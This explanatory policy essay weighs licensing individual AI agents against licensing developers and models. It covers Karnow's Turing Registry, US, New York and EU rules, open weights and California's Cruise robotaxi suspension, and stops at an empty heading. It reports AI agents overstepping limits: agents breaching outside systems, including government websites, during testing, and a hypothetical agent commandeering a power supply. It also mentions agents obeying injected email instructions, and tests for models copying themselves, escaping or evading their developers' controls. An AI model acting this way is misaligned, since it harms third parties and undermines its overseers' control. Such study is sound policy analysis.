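# Licensing Individual AI Agents or Licensing Their Developers

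## What it means to license an AI instance

A licence, such as those held by drivers, pilots and doctors, is a permission to operate that carries conditions and that an authority can suspend or withdraw. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things, running code or moving a machine, as well as answering questions. As agents have spread, lawyers and regulators have begun to ask whether agents should need licences too. If so, someone has to decide whether to license the company that built the underlying AI, the AI itself, each separate agent at work, or the person or firm that deployed the agent.

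Several parties already share responsibility for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. It divides this work among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can make an agent safe alone.

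### One shop and its purchasing agent

An AI instance is one deployed agent, with its own instructions, tools, permissions and memory. Suppose a bicycle shop wants an agent to order its inner tubes. It rents access to a model, which is a trained network that can run in any number of copies at once. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The shop writes some instructions (keep forty tubes of each size, prefer suppliers who deliver within a week), connects the model to its stock list, its email and a payment card with a $500 weekly limit, and gives it a file for notes on suppliers. This setup is one instance, and a florist could create a quite different one from the same model.

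The shop is the deployer because it puts the agent to work. The operator is whoever is answerable for the agent while it runs. Here that is also the shop, but it would be a contractor if the shop paid one to handle its purchasing. If the shop used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it could run the agent on its own computer, and the developer would have no part in the daily operation.

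Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried something close to this in 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company had Claude run a small office vending machine and told it to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers well enough, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss.

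Other writers use these words differently. The European Union's AI Act separates the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses that system under its own authority; a software firm that sold the bicycle shop a ready-made purchasing agent would be the system provider. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, call the company that runs the AI for its users the deployer, and for them an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Regenerating an answer creates a new one. (Where one instance stops and the next begins turns out to be a hard problem once software copies itself.)

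### Registration, licence, type approval, recall

Registering a thing means listing it with the person responsible for it. Nobody has to judge that it is safe. The shop's agent would get a number that leads to the shop's owner. The entry can also include other details. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and a fuller tier records its function, its deployer, the data it may access and how autonomous it is.

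A licence adds conditions, such as a spending cap or a duty to keep logs. The authority can also revoke it, after which the agent may no longer operate. Under type approval, a single approval of a design covers every copy made to it. A recall takes products out of use after they have reached customers.

Customers don't return software to its manufacturer, so a recall of an AI system works by other means. Under EU law, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, and they can also ask third parties to restrict the interface through which customers reach it. If the bicycle shop's agent and the florist's agent both depend on that interface, both stop working.

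All of these can attach at five different places.

| Attached to | Registration | Permission | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | The developer enters its name on a public list | The developer needs a licence to train or sell models | The developer loses the right to sell |
| The design | The model version goes on a list | Type approval covers every copy | A recall reaches every copy |
| The unit | The shop's agent gets its own number | The agent must pass a check before it may spend | That one agent loses its credential |
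| The operator | The shop's owner goes on record as answerable | The owner needs a permit to run purchasing agents | The owner must switch off all of them |
| The use | The shop reports large orders placed by software | Software may place large orders only with permission | The agent stops buying but may go on counting stock |

A unit-level rule, like the one in the third row, applies to each individual machine or agent. It needs an agent identifier, a code or credential that an agent presents to show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links to the incident and maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747 and can also provide information about all 747s.

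### Five questions for any scheme

Schemes that sound alike can work very differently in practice. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. *What needs the licence?* It might be the developer, the model, the shop's agent, the shop, or only orders above a certain sum.
2. *Who checks it?* A public authority, an insurer and a private certifier have different incentives, and some schemes let applicants vouch for themselves.
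3. *How does anyone spot a violator?* A supplier who receives an order by email has to be able to tell that software sent it, which software, and whether its papers are in order.
4. *What can the authority withdraw, and how fast?* This is a question about enforcement levers, the things an authority can demand, withhold or withdraw to change behaviour. If suppliers check a credential at every order, cancelling it bites at the next order. Proceedings against a developer are likely to take far longer.
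5. *What escapes?* Candidates include agents on downloaded models, operators abroad, and suppliers who would rather not ask.

### From the Turing Registry to the licensed developer

*Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) offered an answer to most of these questions. Courts compensate victims by identifying which cause of an injury should count legally (the "proximate" cause). Karnow expected software agents to work in shifting groups, written by different people and spread over many machines, so that no judge could identify the one responsible. He proposed abandoning that search and setting up a "Turing Registry" of certified, insured agents.

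Under Karnow's proposal, a developer would submit an agent to the Registry for examination. His example is a program that learns its owner's travel habits and books flights and hotels, similar to the bicycle shop's buyer. The Registry asks how likely the agent is to deal with agents outside the travel business, what it can decide on its own, how it responds to remote instructions, and how quickly it cancels itself when launched into another network. It uses the answers to set a premium, which is higher for more capable agents because Karnow assumed that risk rises with intelligence. After the developer pays, the Registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the agent, and airlines and hotels admit only agents that carry one. The Registry then pays for any damage a certified agent helps cause, regardless of who is at fault. For example, it would pay if the agent blocked out five floors of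 a hotel over Christmas as a precaution.

Under Karnow's scheme, the program needs the certificate, something like an insurer checks it, and airlines and hotels turn away programs that don't comply. Karnow describes no procedure for cancelling a certificate, but he does acknowledge other gaps. If an agent commandeers a power supply and causes a brownout, the people affected may have no claim on the Registry. A worse problem is that a copy of a program is indistinguishable from the original, and a program that modifies itself drifts away from the code that the Registry examined. Karnow likened identifying such agents to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He proposed tagging messages instead, so that a host would refuse any message without an authentic tag, whichever program had sent it. This removes the need to define where the agent begins and ends, but a valid tag would not show that the program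 behind it still behaves like the one that passed the examination.

Karnow also relied on hosts to police the system out of self-interest. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who propose their own public register in *How to Count AIs* (2026), doubt that such market pressure would be enough. Money launderers prefer unregistered partners. Other businesses will skip the check because it costs money and because they cannot be blamed for what they did not know. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the AI. They conclude that the law would eventually have to make registration compulsory.

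The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, called for an EU-wide register of advanced robots, limited to categories where this was "relevant and necessary". The register's stated purpose was traceability, and it involved no safety test. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, similar to car insurance, backed by a compensation fund. Each robot would have an individual registration number, which anyone dealing with the robot could use to look up the fund, its contributors and the limits of its liability.

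The annex to the resolution contains a "licence for designers" and a "licence for users", but these read as codes of conduct (designers should build in kill switches, users may not turn a robot into a weapon), and the annex gives no one the power to issue or revoke them. The bicycle shop's agent would probably have fallen outside the whole scheme, because the European Parliament listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a smart robot, and a purchasing agent has no body.

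The resolution did not bind the European Commission, which could decline but had to give reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017). The Commission replied that May. The National Law Review's account of its plans lists product liability and product safety rules, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, but no general register of robots.

By 2023 attention had moved from the machine to its developer, with proposals to require companies to have a licence to develop the most capable models. Interest in licensing individual agents returned as agents became useful. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), for instance, raises the possibility of a digital version of occupational licensing, under which agents would need specialised training before working in law, finance or critical infrastructure.

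### Why the single agent might be the right target

Anthropic repeated the vending machine experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A type approval based on the office trial would have covered the newsroom too. Two sites are a tiny sample, and the journalists may have pushed harder than Anthropic's staff did. But the people who deal with an agent are part of its setting, and inspecting the model would not have identified them.

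Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, and that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone has combined these. For example, the bicycle shop could raise the agent's weekly card limit from $500 to $50,000 and let it act on emails from strangers. The most the shop could lose in a week would then be a hundred times larger, without any change to the model.

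A second argument for distinguishing between instances is that it helps investigators find out what happened. Chan and colleagues note that two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, because an attacker hijacked one of them, or because one malfunctioned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers that let investigators tell otherwise identical instances apart. This matters for remedies as well as for blame. If an attacker has hijacked only the bicycle shop's agent, an authority that can act only on the model has to stop the florist's agent too.

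Arbel and colleagues go further and want the law to act on AI agents directly, including by granting or denying them permissions and licences. They argue that owners will not see most of what their agents decide, so penalties on owners will often be ineffective.

These arguments show that somebody should look at an agent's tools, permissions and setting, but not quite that each agent needs a licence, since a rule on uses or operators can cover the same things. For example, "No software may place an order above $10,000 without a human signature" restricts permissions without referring to individual agents. Some dangers also come from the model itself. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model's developer can prevent more reliably than a thousand downstream firms each building the same safeguard.

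### Numbers, copies and cost

The most obvious objection to licensing each agent is that there could be too many to inspect. Bovell, in *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, a popular essay in favour of licensing, imagines a company with 100,000 agents and immediately rules out licensing them all. Only agents that do things like handling high-value transactions or negotiating outside the firm would be covered, all under a single corporate licence, which is in practice a licence for the operator. Inspecting 100,000 agents for one hour each would keep about 55 inspectors busy for a year. The EU's AI Office, whose duties extend far beyond agents, reportedly had 125 staff in total in late 2025.

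According to *AI Identity* (2026), anyone with a model's parameters can run many instances at once, so no authority can enforce a rule of one licence per instance unless it ties each instance to particular hardware. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, which leaves nothing lasting to attach an identity to. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and brings in cheaper agents to help. When federal investigators arrive three months later, the helpers no longer exist, so revoking their licences would achieve nothing.

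The effort involved in licensing AI instances depends on the kind of scheme a government has in mind. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design that verifies each person's identity once. The owner then links each new agent in a short step by registering its cryptographic key, and sub-agents that share the parent's connection to its tools inherit the link automatically. Registration therefore takes little effort even for people with many agents.

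It does little to reduce the cost of a licence meant to certify safety. *AI Identity* notes that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that proves an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour. Somebody would still have to examine the bicycle shop's instructions, tools and card limit, and examine them again whenever the shop changed them, even a day later.

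## Licensing the developer or the model

The bicycle shop and the florist rent the same model, so a government can regulate the company that trained it instead of examining each shop's settings. It can license the company to train and sell models under set conditions, or it can require separate approval for each model. Most proposals combine the two and cover only "frontier" models, the most capable at the time, and the few companies that build them.

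### From threshold to withdrawal

A regime of this kind starts with a threshold, so that it doesn't require a license for every student who trains a small network. The usual measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in New York and California. A developer can calculate this before training starts. But training methods improve, so an equally capable model may take far fewer operations to train next year.

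Lawmakers can instead base the threshold on spending. An early New York State Senate version of the state's law applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute. It also addressed distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, because the smaller model can fall below a compute threshold. A capability threshold, such as whether the model can break into a computer network unaided, tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to build and test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

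A developer above the threshold registers with the authority. Evaluators then try to get the model to do dangerous things, such as exploiting software flaws, helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's controls. The authority compares the results with a standard and approves the model, approves it with conditions, or rejects it. After release, the developer reports serious incidents and major changes. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the authority can fine the developer, order it to stop offering the model, or revoke the licence. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can obey by closing the interface customers use to reach it.

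A government can leave out any of these steps. Without the approval step, the developer has to identify itself and report, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. As of December 2026, most existing law is of this weaker kind.

### The licence proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended to a Senate subcommittee creating an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for independent audits.

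In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a fuller argument. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that capabilities spread quickly once someone has developed them. They therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, such as licensing, which they acknowledged could slow innovation and help incumbents.

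In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework centred on an independent licensing body. Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition, would have needed a licence. Licensed developers would have had to test models before release and report incidents, and the body could have audited the companies.

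Congress enacted none of this. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government later turned against even state regulation of frontier AI, while agreement grew around the milder idea that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophic harm, was vetoed in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less. Blumenthal and Hawley continued their effort, and in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

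### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law requires only disclosure, so developers don't have to register or ask permission.

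New York's RAISE Act covers the same companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both laws use the same compute benchmark and class a developer as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and to alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

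The New York law also contains a registration requirement that resembles a licence. Under the section on registration in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. A company must supply its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, pay its share of the regulator's costs, and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. The regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but the act gives it no power to refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous, or to suspend one later.

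The penalty for not registering is also small. After a notice and a hearing, the regulator can charge $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. A company that went a year without registering would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general can seek larger penalties if a large developer hides an incident, misleads the public about its safety practices or violates its own framework. Those penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

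New York opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, and companies have until 1 January to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one. A laboratory with billions in investment but no products on sale could therefore train a model above 10²⁶ operations without registering. It would still have to publish a basic report on any model it released and report incidents, but the clause on million-dollar fines names only large developers.

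The EU AI Act goes further than either state. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need approval before release, so the Act isn't a licensing scheme either. But the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

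### Three bills in Congress

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Roll Call (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary reviews of new frontier models shortly before a group of House members released a 269-page draft law in June 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump in September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

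By early December, Congress had three more serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues call only one proposal a licensing regime, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. It would require developers to get approval for each advanced model before releasing it, and independent organisations would do the testing.

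The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would have to act to stop a model with this veto, whereas under MONITOR a model could not be deployed until the authority approved it. The draft goes further than either a licence or a veto by letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

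Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verifiers. The July 2026 version would have required model documentation, audits and incident reports. It also provided for emergency orders, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A developer could have asked for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have had to justify the order. A developer that disobeyed could have been fined up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with New York's penalty of $1,000 per day for failing to register.

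| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Type | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration of the developer, with disclosure | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notification of the model, with safety duties | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Disclosure and outside evaluation | The government can block a dangerous model |
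| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licence for each model | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing against binding standards | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

A government can also stop a model without licensing anything. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has gone to court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If Florida wins, OpenAI will face something like a licence condition, even though no legislature has passed one.

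### A handful of companies and one correction

The practical case for regulating developers is that there are few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each released four major models a year and each model took 1,000 hours of work to evaluate, about eleven full-time inspectors could evaluate them all. Checking one company's 100,000 agents for an hour each would take five times as many inspectors.

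A fine can also matter to these companies because they have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, known offices and products they want to keep selling, whereas whoever set up a rogue purchasing agent may be bankrupt or impossible to find. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defended the July version of FRONTIER on similar grounds, saying it focused on a "handful of companies".

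The other advantage of licensing the developer or the model is that one correction can reach every customer. Suppose evaluators find that a model follows instructions hidden in suppliers' emails and will send money to anyone who asks in the right way. The developer can retrain the model and replace the version behind its interface, and every business using that interface gets the correction without doing anything. A regulator licensing individual agents would have to find all these businesses first. But a mistaken order to withdraw the model would also stop every business that depends on it, including those whose agents only count stock.

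All of this depends on competent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring approval before release works only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. The agency it discusses is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. If CAISI fell behind, the government would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. The institute suggests that, because there are so few AI laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. SAFE relies on government testing, while MONITOR and FRONTIER use outside organisations.

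### Whether a licence protects the incumbents

Companies that already have a licence tend to benefit when others find it hard to get one. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, raised this problem for the Brookings Institution in *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), soon after Altman's testimony. It looked suspicious that the head of a leading AI company was asking for a barrier to his competitors.

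Thresholds partly address the objection. Neither a start-up with $20 million in revenue nor the bicycle shop has to register in New York. Above the threshold, however, the burden is heavier for smaller companies. If an evaluation cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Waiting for approval could hurt a young company more than the fee, since it may have only one model to sell, while an established company can live off its existing products.

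This makes the objection much stronger against MONITOR than against New York's RAISE, which requires a form and some reports but lets a company release its model the same day. A regime that requires approval could reduce the harm by setting deadlines for decisions and funding evaluations with a revenue-based levy, though a deadline makes an overworked agency more likely to approve something without adequate review.

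Dropping licensing wouldn't end incumbents' influence on Congress, because they can also shape the rules without asking for a licence. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Established companies may therefore prefer a light federal rule to a strict one that keeps competitors out.

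### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan take a different view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment. They accept that frontier AI may need regulation but think the law should usually apply to companies based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development, rather than to models based on training compute.

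One reason is that training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. Developers now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, and that compute doesn't count towards the training total. Companies also keep changing their models, so regulators who license models have to decide which changes create a new one. And a compute threshold for models may cover a small firm that poses little danger, or miss a large one that has found a method that needs less compute.

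The other reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. It may protect its model's parameters poorly, ignore warnings from its own staff, or give a powerful model access to its internal systems long before any customer sees it. A test at release would come too late for that last problem. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing.

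Financial regulators already work like this, supervising a bank as a whole as well as the products it sells. But if regulators look only at large companies, a small firm could use distillation to build a dangerous model cheaply and stay below any spending threshold. Companies could also split up to stay under it, which New York tries to prevent by combining affiliates' revenue. A sensible law could use company size to decide who must have security, record-keeping and internal oversight, and apply a separate capability test to unusually dangerous models, whoever develops them.

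RAISE is already a hybrid of this sort. Compute determines which models the law covers, revenue determines which developers have the heavier duties, and most of those duties concern how the company manages risk. The SAFE draft also combines the two, since its evaluators would be based inside the company and test individual models before internal use.

### The settings that a developer's licence leaves out

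Neither approach covers the bicycle shop's decision to raise its agent's card limit to $50,000 after the developer has passed every evaluation. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the federal draft of June 2026 did not directly cover most deployers, and the state laws are also aimed at developers.

The definitions of harm exclude most of what could go wrong at the shop. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. If 100,000 shops each lost $20,000 to separate purchasing mistakes, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer would not have to report them as a catastrophe because they came from separate incidents.

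Developers can pass some rules down to their customers. A licence condition might require a developer to ban certain uses in its contracts, watch for signs of misuse and close the accounts of customers who ignore the terms. The SAFE draft would give developers a financial reason to do this by making them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer facing that liability might insist that any agent with a payment card have a spending cap.

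The developer would still know less than the shop does. It can see the requests that reach its model, but the card limit may exist only in the bank's records, and the shop's owner may have promised a supplier something by phone. Closer monitoring would also mean that a few AI companies read the business correspondence of millions of customers. Developers are better placed to fix general weaknesses, such as obeying strangers' emails, than to decide whether a particular shop should let software spend $50,000.

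### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model loses control over even its general weaknesses once it publishes the weights, which are the trained parameters stored as files. If an authority revokes the developer's licence, the developer can take the files off its website, and the authority can press other sites and cloud companies to remove them too. But people who have already downloaded the files can run the complete model without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch off their copies or make them install a correction. They can also remove the safeguards with further training, and agents built on their copies may never appear in any register.

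The effect of an order blocking a closed model depends on how soon open-weight developers catch up. Suppose they are six months behind, and the Commerce Secretary blocks a closed model because it is too good at breaking into computer systems. A downloadable model with similar skills might then arrive six months after the blocked one would have gone on sale. Software companies could use that time to find and repair flaws, so the order would help, but it would only delay the problem. The delay could be longer if open-weight developers rely on distilling commercial models, because they couldn't distill an unreleased one. It could be shorter for a skill they concentrate on.

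The order of the steps therefore matters more for open-weight models. A government can allow the release of a closed model, watch what happens and withdraw it later, whereas approval before publication is the only decision that affects every copy of an open one. Incident reports can still warn people and help investigators, but they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded. This is a good argument for requiring approval before someone publishes the weights of a highly capable model, even in a country that asks only for disclosure from companies that keep their weights private. However, researchers and small firms would lose access to some models that turn out to be harmless.

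Timing is a weakness of the SAFE draft in particular. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight developers were six months behind, they would match the closed models of December 2026 by June 2027, at least a year before those measures applied.

An American approval requirement would also do little about a developer that never applied. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in New York, wherever the developer trained them, but a fine is hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the state. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host an unapproved foreign model, which would make the model harder to use on a large scale but would not remove copies that small businesses run on their own computers.

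## Road vehicles: registration, driving licences and permits for driverless fleets

For an ordinary car, governments regulate the design, the individual vehicle, the insurance and the driver. When California and Britain made rules for self-driving cars, they had to decide who should hold the permission that a human driver used to hold. Both chose companies, partly because every car running the same software drives in much the same way.

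### Five layers on an ordinary car

Manufacturers can't sell a car until its design meets safety standards. In Britain and the European Union, an authority checks a sample against standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and other features before granting type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them later and investigates complaints. Both systems are meant to catch mistakes that would recur in every car of the same design, such as a badly placed fuel tank.

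The registration plate lets the police trace a car's owner. If a driver hits a cyclist and speeds away, a witness can give them the number. Periodic inspection catches wear, such as thin brake pads. Great Britain requires it every year once a car is three years old, while many American states don't require it at all. Insurance exists because drivers who injure someone often can't afford to compensate them. Only the driving licence depends on a test of how well someone drives.

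| Layer | Attached to | Fault it catches | Effect of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or type approval | The design | A mistake repeated in every car | The maker must stop selling the car, and a recall can repair those already sold |
| Registration | The individual car | An owner whom nobody can trace | That car may not use public roads |
| Inspection | The individual car | Wear and damage | That car stays off the road until someone repairs it |
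| Insurance | The car or its driver | A driver who cannot pay victims | The driver must find another insurer or stop driving |
| Driving licence | The person | Poor skill, bad eyesight, repeated offences | That person may not drive any car |

Losing a licence or a registration makes driving illegal, but it doesn't physically prevent it. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that about one in seven US drivers had no insurance in 2023. In Britain, a Department for Transport roadside survey the same year found that roughly 1.3% of vehicles in traffic had no current vehicle tax. These figures measure different things, but British police have the advantage of cameras that read number plates and check them against national databases.

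Driving licences are harder to check than registration, because a plate doesn't show who is driving. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators has cited an estimate that about three-quarters of drivers with suspended licences keep driving.

### When software drives

A robotaxi, a taxi without a human driver, still has plates, insurance and brakes that wear out, but the driving licence has no obvious equivalent. A driving test examines one person, who then drives one car at a time, whereas driving software can control thousands of cars at once. The company behind the software can also replace it overnight, so a test of this month's version may reveal little about next month's. There is also no driver to receive a ticket or lose a licence.

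For driverless fleets, California replaced the driver's licence with permits for the company. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering rides to the public. An analysis by the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and only six that had received a permit to test without one.

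According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026), a company applying for a deployment permit must specify its cars' "operational design domain", the conditions in which they are meant to drive. These could include city streets but exclude snow, for example. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The company must apply again and get approval before it makes certain changes, such as expanding into a new area.

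A company holds the permit for a driverless fleet, but the evidence for it concerns a design that many cars share, and its conditions restrict where those cars can go.

### California suspends Cruise

Cruise was a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

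Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the car's second movement to the software that detects a collision and chooses a response. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. Pulling over is often sensible after a crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended with the first stop and didn't disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

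Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to Cruise's summary, they found that staff had played or tried to play the full video in their briefings, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But they criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" (Fortune, 2024). Connection problems had interrupted some showings, and Cruise staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. The accounts conflict over what Cruise tried to show, but in both of them its staff left officials to discover the dragging, the most important fact, on their own.

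On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that the company could continue testing with a safety driver. The DMV gave two grounds for suspending the deployment permit: the cars' performance showed they were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either ground can justify a suspension, so a company with good software could still lose its permit for hiding safety information.

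The suspension took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV would then have had up to 21 days to hold one, but the suspension would have continued in the meantime. The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could carry passengers again. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended permit. They could easily spot one by its empty driver's seat, whereas a supplier reading an emailed order for inner tubes has no similar sign that software sent it.

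Two days after the order, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, including cars in other states, where the California DMV has no authority. On 2 November it reported a recall of 950 units of its driving system and said that all of them had the defect. Cruise or GM owned every car, so there were no customers to notify. Cruise installed a fix on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting.

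Cruise never resumed its driverless service. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) shows that it restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024. That November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record by leaving the dragging out of its written account of the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the agreement within three years. In December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources the business would need.

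GM might have reached the same decision without the suspension, because robotaxis were expensive to develop. But a company of GM's size could easily afford a $500,000 fine, whereas the DMV's order stopped Cruise from running its business in its home city.

### Tickets for a car without a driver

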